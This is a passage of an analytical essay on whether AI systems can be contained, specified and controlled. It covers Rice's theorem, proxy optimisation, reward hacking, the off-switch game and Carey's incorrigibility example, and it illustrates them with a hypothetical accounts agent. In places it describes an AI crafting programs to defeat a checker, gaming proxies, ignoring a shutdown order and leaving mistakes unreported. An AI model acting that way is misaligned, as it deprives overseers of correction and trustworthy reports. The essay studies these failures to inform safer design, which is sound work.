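| Deduction | Rice's theorem | One method must be right about every program | Checking fewer programs, or allowing "unknown" as an answer |
| Indistinguishability | A fault that leaves no trace in a machine's output | The controller sees only the output | Looking inside, or adding sensors |
| Induction | No method of learning beats any other on average over all problems | Every conceivable problem is equally likely | Real problems have patterns |
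| Trade-offs | No voting rule meets several reasonable conditions at once | All the conditions must hold in full | Giving up part of one condition |
| Intractability | A calculation that would outlast the universe | The answer must be exact | Approximation, or a smaller problem |

Brcic and Yampolskiy also record how firmly each result has been proved. They mark Rice's theorem as proved, without qualification. For the uncontrollability of AI, they cite an earlier version of Yampolskiy's own argument, and they mark the proof as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions". A degenerate condition is an unusual special case, and the order "Disobey!" is presumably one.

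They conclude that the limits on deduction rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. Even this is slightly too strong, as the noughts and crosses program shows. The limits rule out a general method that could provide such a guarantee for any system.

### Three ways to live with Rice's theorem

The month after the journal version appeared, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that engineers need to check only the programs they want to run, not every program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

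We can prove some properties of a particular program without running it. Suppose a payment program takes the first invoice off a list, pays it if the amount is at most $10,000, sends it to a clerk otherwise, and repeats until the list is empty. The program always halts, because the list gets one invoice shorter each time. It never makes a payment above $10,000, because the only instruction to pay comes after the test. Both proofs cover every possible list of invoices.

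Proving that a particular program never halts can be very hard, even when the program is tiny. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty of containment with "busy beavers", tiny programs that run for as long as possible before they halt. They noted that about 40 programs with only five internal states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, has since proved it for one of the two that specialists considered hardest. The bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, then settled the question for all five-state programs. They succeeded even though no general method exists. But the effort required is also discouraging, because it took a large group of people to understand programs far simpler than a pocket calculator.

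A halting checker can avoid wrong answers if it is allowed to answer "unknown". For example, a checker could run a program for up to a million steps and record the computer's complete state at each step. If the program stops, the checker answers "halts". If a state repeats, it answers "runs for ever", because the program will keep repeating the same steps. Otherwise it answers "unknown".

The countdown gets "halts" and the light switch gets "runs for ever". The search for an even number gets "unknown", because its numbers keep growing and no state repeats. The prankster's program also gets "unknown", so there is no prediction for it to contradict.

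A harm checker can work in the same way, and a cautious company would run only the programs that it passes as safe. The checker would never pass a harmful program, but it would reject some harmless ones, so this would not be containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. They say people must accept a nonzero error rate, but the errors can all be unnecessary refusals. The checker could still be useless, because it may return "unknown" for nearly every program of interest.

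**Developers can choose to build only what can be checked.** Suppose a company's programming language has only one kind of loop, "repeat this *n* times", and the programmer has to fix *n* before the loop starts. Every program in this language halts. A programmer can't use it to write the endless search for an even number, but can write a search through the first billion. If the language's only payment instruction also includes the $10,000 test, no program written in it can break the limit, and nobody needs to inspect the programs one by one.

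Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach for superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change has to use a fully general language and take the state of the world as input. CSER replies that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, and that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER is more convincing about loops, because a calculation that never ends is no use to anyone, so a generous time limit would do little harm. But developers have been moving away from restricting what programs an AI can run, and many now let AI agents write and run their own code. A company can still put a time limit on that code and block its access to the company's bank account.

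CSER is less convincing when it says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, because the search for an even number takes a few lines of code. CSER also accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences even if no theorem rules out predicting them, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

### What if the AI is the prankster?

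The theorems might matter more if an AI were trying to get past the checker. Programs that defeat a given checker are rare among those that engineers write, but a clever system that knew how the checker worked could write one on purpose. Similarly, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that people run billions of programs on their phones without proof that they are safe, and nothing terrible happens, but that the same confidence may not be justified for a superintelligence that adapts.

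The prankster's trick works only on a checker that has to answer yes or no. If a checker passes a program only when it has a valid proof, an AI can't get a harmful program through by cleverness alone, just as nobody can find a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 5. A clever AI could still exploit other weaknesses, such as a bug in the checker or a harm that nobody thought to include in the property being proved. Those are real worries about a very capable AI, but they don't depend on Turing's theorem.

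Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) still make the strongest version of the claim in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They use the halting problem to argue that perfect alignment with human values is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general AI, and suggest letting AIs with different goals keep one another in check. To test this, they had language models debate ten ethical topics while a human or another model tried to provoke them. Openly available models often changed their position, but companies' closed models rarely did.

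The paper describes the closed models as less controllable for this reason. But a developer who had trained a model to keep following its rules when strangers argue against them would call the same result a success. The experiment measured opinions and tone in 1,029 comments, so it can't show whether a mixture of disagreeing AIs would prevent any harm.

### Restricting construction so that the theorem does not apply

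Melo and colleagues prove their own undecidability result and then propose a way to avoid it. They assume there is already a judge, a program that looks at an AI's input and output and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They show that no verifier can decide, for every possible AI, whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. The proof reuses the prankster's trick. An AI can contain a copy of the verifier, run it on its own code, and give an unacceptable output if the verifier approves the AI.

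The result covers arbitrary AIs, so Melo and colleagues suggest restricting how AIs are built. Developers could start with a few parts that they have proved acceptable and combine them only in ways that keep the whole system acceptable. They could build an unlimited number of acceptable systems this way.

The system must first halt, because a judge can't assess an output that never arrives. An ordinary neural network always halts, since it turns an input into an output with a fixed number of simple calculations. Developers can then add a filter that runs the judge on every output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default, such as "hold this invoice for a clerk" for the accounts agent. Every output of the filtered system passes the judge's check, whatever the network does.

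Loops can undo this guarantee. In the preprint of the same work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model writes its answer piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which it might never do. Developers therefore cap the length. An agent runs the model inside another loop, and a judge that approves each output separately may miss their combined effect, such as two $6,000 payments that together exceed a $10,000 limit.

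Melo and colleagues' remedy is a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They would like only about 32 final states, so that specialists could examine each one. A step limit might suit a payment run that has to end on Friday, but it is much less suitable for an agent that is supposed to work for months. They accept that it would reduce what the system can do.

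Halting resolves the undecidability of alignment, as the journal title says, but only in the narrow sense that it makes the question of whether an AI is aligned answerable. Melo and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that an AI that always halts can still be misaligned. Most of the difficulty now lies in writing the judge, a program that has to recognise an acceptable payment. They call this the main practical difficulty of their filter.

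### Real computers are finite

Turing's theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with *M* bits of memory has at most 2^*M* possible states, so if it runs without outside input, it must halt or return to an earlier state within that many steps. The halting problem is therefore solvable in principle for any real computer, by running it long enough to see which happens.

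However, going through every possible state would take far too long. Forty bytes of memory, enough for a short line of text, have about 10^96 possible states, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Checking a neural network on every possible input is impractical for the same reason. In their preprint, Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable number of steps. A supercomputer making a billion billion checks a second could check that many inputs in two weeks, but 80 bits hold only ten characters. A 100-character invoice has more than 10^240 possible versions.

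For real systems, then, the obstacle is the work a proof takes rather than impossibility, and the amount of work depends heavily on how somebody built the program. The proof about the payment program took two sentences and covered more lists of invoices than any computer could try, because a programmer had put the test directly before the instruction to pay. Training also gives a neural network a lot of structure, but nobody chose that structure to make proofs short.

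### Designing for checkability

Suppose a regulator wants a single test that always decides correctly whether any AI system a company might submit is safe. Rice's theorem shows that no such test can exist. The regulator could instead require each company to submit a proof that its system has certain properties, and reject any system without one. A computer can routinely check such a proof, even though finding it may have taken years. The bbchallenge collaborators wrote their result in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, so a sceptic doesn't have to repeat their work.

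Haider draws a more defeatist lesson from the theorems in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*. She defines complete control as predicting everything an AI will do and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. She recommends giving up on perfect control and managing risk instead, with monitoring and human oversight. That is sensible advice for the parts of a system that nobody can prove anything about, but the theorems are no reason to give up on proofs where they are possible.

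A developer who trains an accounts agent with direct access to the bank, and only then asks whether it is safe, has to analyze billions of weights. If she designs the system from the start so that a short program outside the model enforces a payment limit, she only has to check that program.

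## Can what people want from an AI system be fully specified?

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine may do exactly what people told it and still ruin them. He imagined a machine that plans for war by playing a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns before his master comes home.

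The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" follows its instructions perfectly, so a proof that it does so wouldn't have helped the apprentice. Similarly, proving that an accounts agent stays within a $10,000 limit doesn't prevent it from paying a fraudster.

### Why specifications have gaps

People can't foresee every case. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, expecting it to race. Instead, the boat went round in circles hitting the targets that earned points and never finished the course. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses this case to show how a reward that is right in every situation the designer considered can still be wrong in another.

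People also know things they can't put into words. A bookkeeper with 20 years' experience may feel that an invoice looks wrong but be unable to write a rule that would catch the next one. Training on human ratings avoids part of this problem, because raters can recognise a good answer without having to define one. But it leaves the developer without a written specification.

Finally, people want conflicting things. A finance chief may want to hold on to cash for as long as possible, while the purchasing manager wants to pay suppliers early to keep them friendly. There is no right payment date until somebody decides on one, so thinking harder about what "the company" wants won't reveal it. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that human morality varies so much with context and history that the idea of a universally moral AI is ill-defined. That is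 a problem for anyone who wants to write down humanity's values, but it matters much less for an accounts agent, because companies, courts and parliaments regularly settle conflicts without first agreeing on morality. The agent then follows the decision, even though some of the people affected will dislike it.

### Why incomplete contracts work

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one person hires another, the ideal agreement would be a complete contract, which states what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, but almost nobody writes one. Even a simple agreement to buy 100 pounds of peas for $200 next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

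Some gaps in contracts are mistakes, but others are sensible. Lawyers charge for their time, so covering a remote possibility may cost more than it is worth. The parties may also prefer to wait and renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, think AI developers are in the same position, and call errors in the specified reward "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

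Incomplete contracts still work because courts and social norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a worker and a robot that are each rewarded for every box they carry across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the worker walks round it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would probably feel bad about breaking the vase anyway. The robot's reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over.

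Adding a rule against breaking vases doesn't solve the problem. Nobody cares about the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment for dying patients, though those patients may care a great deal if the vase is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want an AI that can work out what the community would say about a new case, as the worker does. They consider writing a community's norms into the machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. This was a research proposal in 2018, and they had no method for building such an AI.

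The economics of contracts also suggests that an incomplete measure of performance can be worse than none. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect everything the test leaves out. Mechanics paid per repair have a reason to recommend unnecessary ones. Similarly, a company that can measure how fast its agent clears invoices, but not how carefully, may do better if it doesn't reward speed very strongly.

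The comparison between an AI agent and a human worker is weak on enforcement. A worker has wages and a reputation to lose, and a court can make her pay for a vase she breaks. An AI agent has no wages or reputation to lose, so a court can only act against the company behind it. The norms still exist, but the agent needs some other reason to follow them.

### The mathematics of leaving something out

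Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which a gap in a specification is disastrous rather than harmless. In their model, a person cares about several goods, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot pursues a proxy, a measurable target that counts only some of the goods.

To see how this goes wrong, suppose a company cares about three goods, say speed, low costs and the goodwill of its suppliers. The value of a state is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The company starts with 3 units of each, worth √3 + √3 + √3 ≈ 5.20. It then gives an AI a budget of 12 units to divide among the goods. An even split, (4, 4, 4), would be worth 6, the most the budget allows.

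The AI's proxy counts only the first two goods, so the AI first adds the three extra units to those, then starts taking units from the third.

| State | Proxy (first two goods) | True value (all three) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3) | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 3) | 4.24 | 5.97 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| (5.5, 5.5, 1) | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The AI ends at (6, 6, 0), so the company is worse off than at the start even though it has a third more resources. The proxy rises throughout. The true value also rises at first and drops below its starting point only when about a tenth of a unit of goodwill is left, so a company that ran a short trial would conclude that the AI was doing well.

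Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be much worse than this. Under two conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that leaves out at least one good eventually pushes the true value below any level you care to name:

- **Every extreme is impossible or bad.** If the world changes far enough in any direction, it reaches a state that resources don't allow or that the person dislikes. (Formally, the feasible states worth at least any given amount form a closed and bounded set.) This tends to hold when each extra unit of a good is worth less or costs more than the last.
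- **Something the proxy leaves out can get bad enough.** At least one omitted good must be able to fall so low that gains elsewhere can't make up for it.

The model also assumes that more of each good is always better, and that the robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible. The three-goods example doesn't meet the second condition, because goodwill can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 4.90. If the omitted good were the company's bank balance, which can fall far below zero, the loss could be far greater.

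The same model suggests two remedies. One is to make the AI leave alone whatever its proxy doesn't count. In the example, it would then stop at (4.5, 4.5, 3), worth 5.97, almost the maximum. This is difficult because the AI has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. At (4.5, 4.5, 3) the company could notice that goodwill has become the scarcest good, and tell the AI to balance speed against goodwill while leaving costs alone. That gives (3.75, 4.5, 3.75), worth 5.99, and further rounds bring the value closer to 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. The company never needs a complete specification, but it must notice which good is running short, and the AI must let it change the target. If the AI changes things faster than people can react, the revisions may come too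 late.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Some omissions do no harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if a change in the system's behaviour could raise the proxy score but lower the true value. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no change in its behaviour can raise its score and lower the true value. If she rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which she would prefer.

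This safety disappears once the robot can clean a room with some probability, rather than always or never. The reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, for example, is no longer safe. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days out of ten scores an average of 0.9 a day, while the true value averages 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, its score rises to 1 but the true value falls to 1.

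Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose among its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true value does or gives them all the same score. This holds even among behaviours that score close to the maximum. If the system has a finite list of possible behaviours, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither a copy of the true value nor useless, though finding it may require knowing the true value.

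Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if it could go wrong, even if training never finds the harmful change. In the example, the owner loses something only if the robot was already cleaning the kitchen for no reward, which it had no reason to learn to do. In experiments, Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of the nine.

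*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a narrower definition of reward hacking, which applies only if optimising the proxy produces worse results than some ordinary standard of behaviour, such as typical human driving. Safe proxies are possible under this definition, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that its method of correcting a proxy with feedback produces one.

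But a small error in a proxy can cause a large failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward for reaching its goal, then must wait a very long time to receive more. If the proxy also gives a twentieth of that reward for each moment spent in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the agent gets the most proxy reward by staying there forever.

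### Can anyone define "harm"?

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues more generally, using information theory, that any specification of an ambiguous real-world concept, such as harm, is necessarily incomplete. He recommends physical limits on what a system can do, which hold whatever state its software is in.

Even if Young is right, an incomplete definition can be useful. Courts convict people of causing harm without a definition that settles every case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for proving AI systems safe, suggests a stricter definition, under which an event causes harm if it makes things worse than a default and an alternative event would have turned out better.

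This definition is precise, but somebody has to choose the default. Suppose an agent pays a supplier after 30 days, as the contract allows, when the company has always paid after 10. The agent has harmed the supplier if the default is the company's usual practice, but not if it is the contract. We can use the definition to calculate harm once we have decided what people are entitled to expect, but people disagree about that.

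### What published specifications leave to judgment

AI companies now publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", although it is written in ordinary language rather than mathematics. Guo and Wolfe (2026) write in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the Model Spec covers conflicting instructions, risky situations and defaults for matters such as honesty and personality. They also call it a living document, which OpenAI updates when people find new cases.

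OpenAI's Model Spec relies heavily on ranked rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes the 2025 version as a five-level chain of command with specific rules attached. When instructions from different levels conflict, the model is supposed to follow the one from the higher level. But rules at the same level can still conflict, and some require judgment, such as the instruction to respect the spirit of a request as well as its letter.

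Anthropic's 2026 constitution relies more on judgment. It mostly explains values and the reasons for them, and keeps absolute rules for a few things the model must never do, such as helping to build a biological weapon. Judgment is harder to check than a fixed rule, but more likely to work in a case that nobody foresaw.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in model specs. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. In one request, a user wants to tell his board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs, and asks for no caveats.

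The researchers gave over 410,000 such requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. In a varied set of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced strong disagreement across most of the models.

Disagreement between models from different companies proves little, since each company trains its models differently. The more useful test covered five OpenAI models, which share one specification. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether the answers complied with the 2025 Model Spec. On 1,000 random requests, all five OpenAI models passed 76.1 per cent of the time and all five failed 1.1 per cent of the time. On 1,000 requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, these figures were 17.9 and 5.1 per cent.

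When the answers differ widely, all five models are more likely to fail together. This is surprising, because five very different answers should give a better chance that one is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the specification itself is often at fault, and the cases they read support this. One principle requires models to assume that users mean well, while others forbid dangerous help. If a request for risky information could come from an honest researcher, both answering and refusing break a rule.

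The three judges also disagreed with one another, with any two giving the same verdict between 68 and 77 per cent of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because it contained nothing false, and another failed it because leaving out both topics made it inaccurate. Human judges might well disagree in the same way.

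These figures come from requests designed to be hard, so they don't measure how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use. All five models still passed about three-quarters of the random dilemmas. The study is good evidence that a detailed specification still has gaps and contradictions, but weaker evidence of how much they matter.

### Narrow tasks with narrow means

One reply is that nobody needs to specify everything. A chess program has a complete specification because checkmate is all its users want from it. The same is true of a program that sorts a list. Wiener's war machine is dangerous because winning the game is only part of what its country wants.

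A task can be broader than it sounds. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a robot sent to get coffee must also avoid hurting anyone in the break room. Skalse and colleagues make the same point formally. If you treat the reward for a narrow task as a proxy for everything people value, it will be hackable unless you restrict what the system can do.

The chess program is safe because it can only move pieces on a board. An accounts agent with the equally simple goal of clearing all invoices by Friday is much less safe if it can also send emails, edit the supplier register and move money between accounts. The reply therefore works best when a company restricts the agent's means as well as its goal. A company could specify the job quite well if it only let the agent match invoices to orders, but it would give up much of what it wanted an agent for.

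### Systems that stay unsure and ask

Another reply is to stop treating the specification as final. In an assistance game, the AI's goal is to get a person what she wants, but it starts out unsure what that is and learns from what she does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

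Suppose an accounts agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an unusual payment is correct. Making a correct payment is worth 10 and making a wrong one is worth −10. Paying without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks a clerk who always knows the answer, the payment goes through only if it is correct, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

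Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that the robot never gains by disabling its off switch if the person always decides correctly. If the robot is also unsure whether its action would be good or bad, it does strictly better by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

People make mistakes, however. If the clerk gives the wrong answer one time in five, asking is worth 4, which is still more than paying without asking. But if the agent becomes 99 per cent sure that a payment is correct, it does better by paying without asking. Paying is then worth 9.8, while asking is worth 9.7 even if the clerk is wrong only one time in 50.

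Sometimes we want an AI that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But such an AI is worrying if it is sure of itself and wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the person first communicates her preferences. When she isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

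The model also leaves out the time and effort people spend answering questions. An agent that asks about each of 10,000 entries a month saves nobody any work. Watching people takes less of their time, but it reveals less about what they want. A clerk who pays an invoice early, for example, may want the discount or the supplier's goodwill. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when the same action is best under two goals, seeing even a perfectly rational person take it can leave the observer unsure which goal the person has.

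*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more basic objection. An AI that is unsure what people want still needs a description of what they might want, and a programmer can get that description wrong. In Carey's example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI has a sign error, which would make it count a loss as a gain. The AI doesn't know whether an action would help or hurt the person, and an order to shut down is supposed to signal that it would hurt. But with the sign error, the action looks good to the AI in both cases, so it ignores the order.

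In 5 per cent of cases the AI has the error and the action is harmful, so the person loses 50. That lowers her average result by 2.5, and she gains at most 2 from the AI when things go well, so she would be better off without it. If the programmers instead hard-wire the AI to obey the shutdown order, the average result rises to 0.9. Even this fails if the AI can find a way to avoid the situations in which the button works.

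Carey's objection is strong because people need an off switch most when the rest of the design has failed. An AI that relied on uncertainty alone to be safe would have to be unsure about everything that could matter, which Carey considers computationally intractable. Asking is still useful, because an agent that asks about strange payments will catch mistakes that no rule covers. But the company also needs a way to stop the agent that works even when the agent sees no reason to stop.

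### Judgment learned from examples

People who favor relying on an AI system's judgment say that these systems can now fill gaps in their instructions the way people do. Language models are trained on many contracts, court cases and arguments about who should have been more careful. If someone asked one whether a worker should knock over a vase to save a few seconds, the answer would be no. This looks like the access to norms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted, without anyone having to write the norms down.

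AI systems don't always use this knowledge. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. The user's instruction was harmless, but information on the screen made it harmful to carry out. Openly available models did the harm in 71 to 92 per cent of tasks when they acted without reasoning first, and in 18 to 52 per cent when they reasoned. They completed over 90 per cent of matching tasks without a hazard, so they weren't simply confused.

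Adding one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction reduced the rate of harmful actions to between 1 and 22 per cent for all the general-purpose models. These models could recognise the harm, but often didn't unless someone pointed it out. Two agents specialised in using computers still had rates of 72 and 51 per cent with the warning. Companies' closed models rarely took the harmful actions even without the warning, but they also left much of the harmless work undone.

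A model's judgment fills some of the gaps in a specification, and it does this much better when the model reasons before acting. But the weaker models still needed someone to foresee the danger and mention it, which judgment was supposed to make unnecessary.

Examples may also teach a model behaviour that people don't want. Sornette and colleagues point out that human writing records threats, blackmail and one-sided treaties as well as kindness. They argue that a model trained on it learns how people behave under pressure, including behaviour nobody would put in a specification. Their argument is theoretical, but it explains why learning from people is different from learning what people approve of.

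Judgment also varies between models. Zhang and colleagues found that when a specification left room for choice, Anthropic's models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's tended to stress emotional depth, and those of OpenAI and xAI tended to favour efficiency. A company that relies on an agent's judgment to fill gaps in its instructions may therefore get different decisions about its suppliers if it switches to another AI vendor, even if its instructions stay the same.

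## Can a system be controlled if its behaviour cannot be predicted?

An accounts agent that uses its own judgment will sometimes do things nobody expected. Some critics conclude that nobody can control such a system, since a person who doesn't know what it will do next can't make sure it does the right thing. How much this matters depends on why prediction fails. Small errors in what we know about the system may grow until a forecast is useless, which physicists call chaos. There may be no quicker way to find out what a program does than to run it. Or the system may be better at its task than the person trying to predict it.

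### Small errors that grow

In a simplified game of pinball, a player tries to keep a ball bouncing between three round disks. The table is flat and frictionless, so simple geometry determines the ball's path. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows that nobody, however intelligent, can predict this path for more than about 12 bounces.

The difficulty comes from the curve of the disks. If the player's aim is off by a small distance *d*, the ball hits the disk at a point where the surface faces a slightly different way. For a disk of radius *R*, the angle differs by at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this difference, so after travelling a distance *L* to the next disk, the ball is off by at least 2*Ld*/*R*. With a radius of 2 cm and 5 cm between disks, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

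Even an aiming error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum physics rules out making the initial error much smaller.

Much more accurate instruments extend a forecast surprisingly little. Ganguly's *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) gives a general formula for how far ahead we can forecast, *T* = (1/λ) log(δ/*C*ε), where ε is the initial error, δ is the largest error we can accept, λ measures how fast errors grow, and *C* is a constant that depends on the system. On the pinball table, if *C* is 1 and we accept errors of up to 2 cm, we can forecast just over three bounces with a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, and between seven and eight with one 1,000 times as accurate. Ganguly suggests that language models may drift during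 long chains of reasoning for a similar reason, but offers this only as an illustration.

Skilled pinball players still score far more than beginners. Heninger points out that they catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Companies can also avoid what they cannot predict. If nobody can forecast exchange rates, a company can ask its suppliers to invoice in the company's currency, so its accounts agent no longer has to deal with exchange rates.

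### Programs without shortcuts

Prediction can also fail when we know a system's rules and starting state exactly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram studied rows of black and white squares in which a fixed rule sets the colour of each square from the three squares above it. Some of these rules are simple but produce patterns that look random. For these, nobody knows a much better way to find the colour of a square in the millionth row than to work out the rows before it. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

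*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) summarises this idea as the claim that nobody can predict a program's complex behaviour without running the program. That is too strong if it covers every question we might ask about the behaviour. As with Rice's theorem, the lack of a general shortcut doesn't rule out shortcuts for particular programs. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable at a large scale if one ignores the small details. Similarly, an accounts department may be unable to tell which invoices its agent will query next week but know that the agent will query about one in 50, and Hayek would have called this predicting a pattern.

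Even if an agent's behaviour is irreducible, its developer can also run a copy tonight on the invoices the agent will process tomorrow. The copy will do the same things as the agent if it gets the same inputs and random numbers. But the developer can't reproduce in advance how suppliers will answer the agent's emails, so those inputs may differ.

### Systems that are better than us at something

Yampolskiy offers a proof that people can't predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

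The proof only rules out predicting every decision by thought alone. An average player can often predict that a chess champion will recapture a queen. Someone with a copy of a chess program can predict all its moves by running it. This is why Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that the programmers of a superhuman chess program can't predict its exact moves "without machine aid".

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than guessing and that we can make AI safer, but he concludes that unpredictability will always make 100 per cent safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow, because if every action available to a system is acceptable, we don't need to know which one it will choose. For example, a chess program that can only make moves on its board is safe even though nobody can predict its every move.

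The idea that we can't foresee what a smarter mind will do comes largely from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When he proposed a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence, his editor replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The article *Vingean uncertainty* argues that as a system gets better at reaching its goal, we become less sure of its exact actions but more sure of the result. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew that it would try to win.

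Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and you know so little about chess that you give each a 5 per cent chance. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecasts of the next move are identical for the two programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. You suspect that a bizarre move by Deep Blue has a purpose you missed, but assume that the same move by RandomBlue is a blunder. The only difference is that you know Deep Blue chooses its moves to win and is good at it.

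Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves. Nobody writes such a criterion for a language model, so the developer of an accounts agent has to infer its aims from its training and behaviour. Even if she infers them correctly, she may not know how the agent will pursue them. If a competent agent aims to have no unpaid invoices on its list by Friday, she can predict that the list will be empty, but not whether the agent will pay the invoices or delete them.

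Confidence in the result is also reassuring only to people who want that result. Deep Blue's opponent could predict the end of the game as well as its owner could. By the same reasoning, a highly capable AI system with the wrong aim will probably achieve that aim.

We can predict some things about an AI system without knowing its aims. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that the laws of physics would still let us rule out some futures in a world dominated by AI. Similarly, an agent with no access to a company's bank account can't make a payment from it, whatever the agent is trying to do.

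### Control without forecasts

A thermostat can control a room's temperature without a forecast of the weather or of who will leave a window open. The only prediction built into it is that the heater makes the room warmer. If an electrician connects it to an air conditioner by mistake, it will keep making a cold room colder.

People who correct an AI system also need to know in which direction their corrections will change its behaviour. For example, a developer who tries to reduce an agent's mistakes by penalising each one it reports may teach it to leave some unreported.

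Feedback can also come too late. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a cow whose brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when its blood cools. This response can't start until the blood has cooled. Normally the cow reacts sooner, because its skin senses the cold directly. When ice-cold air is driven past the animal, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby point out that control can be perfect, at least in principle, if it reacts to the causes of errors, which is impossible if it reacts only to the errors themselves.

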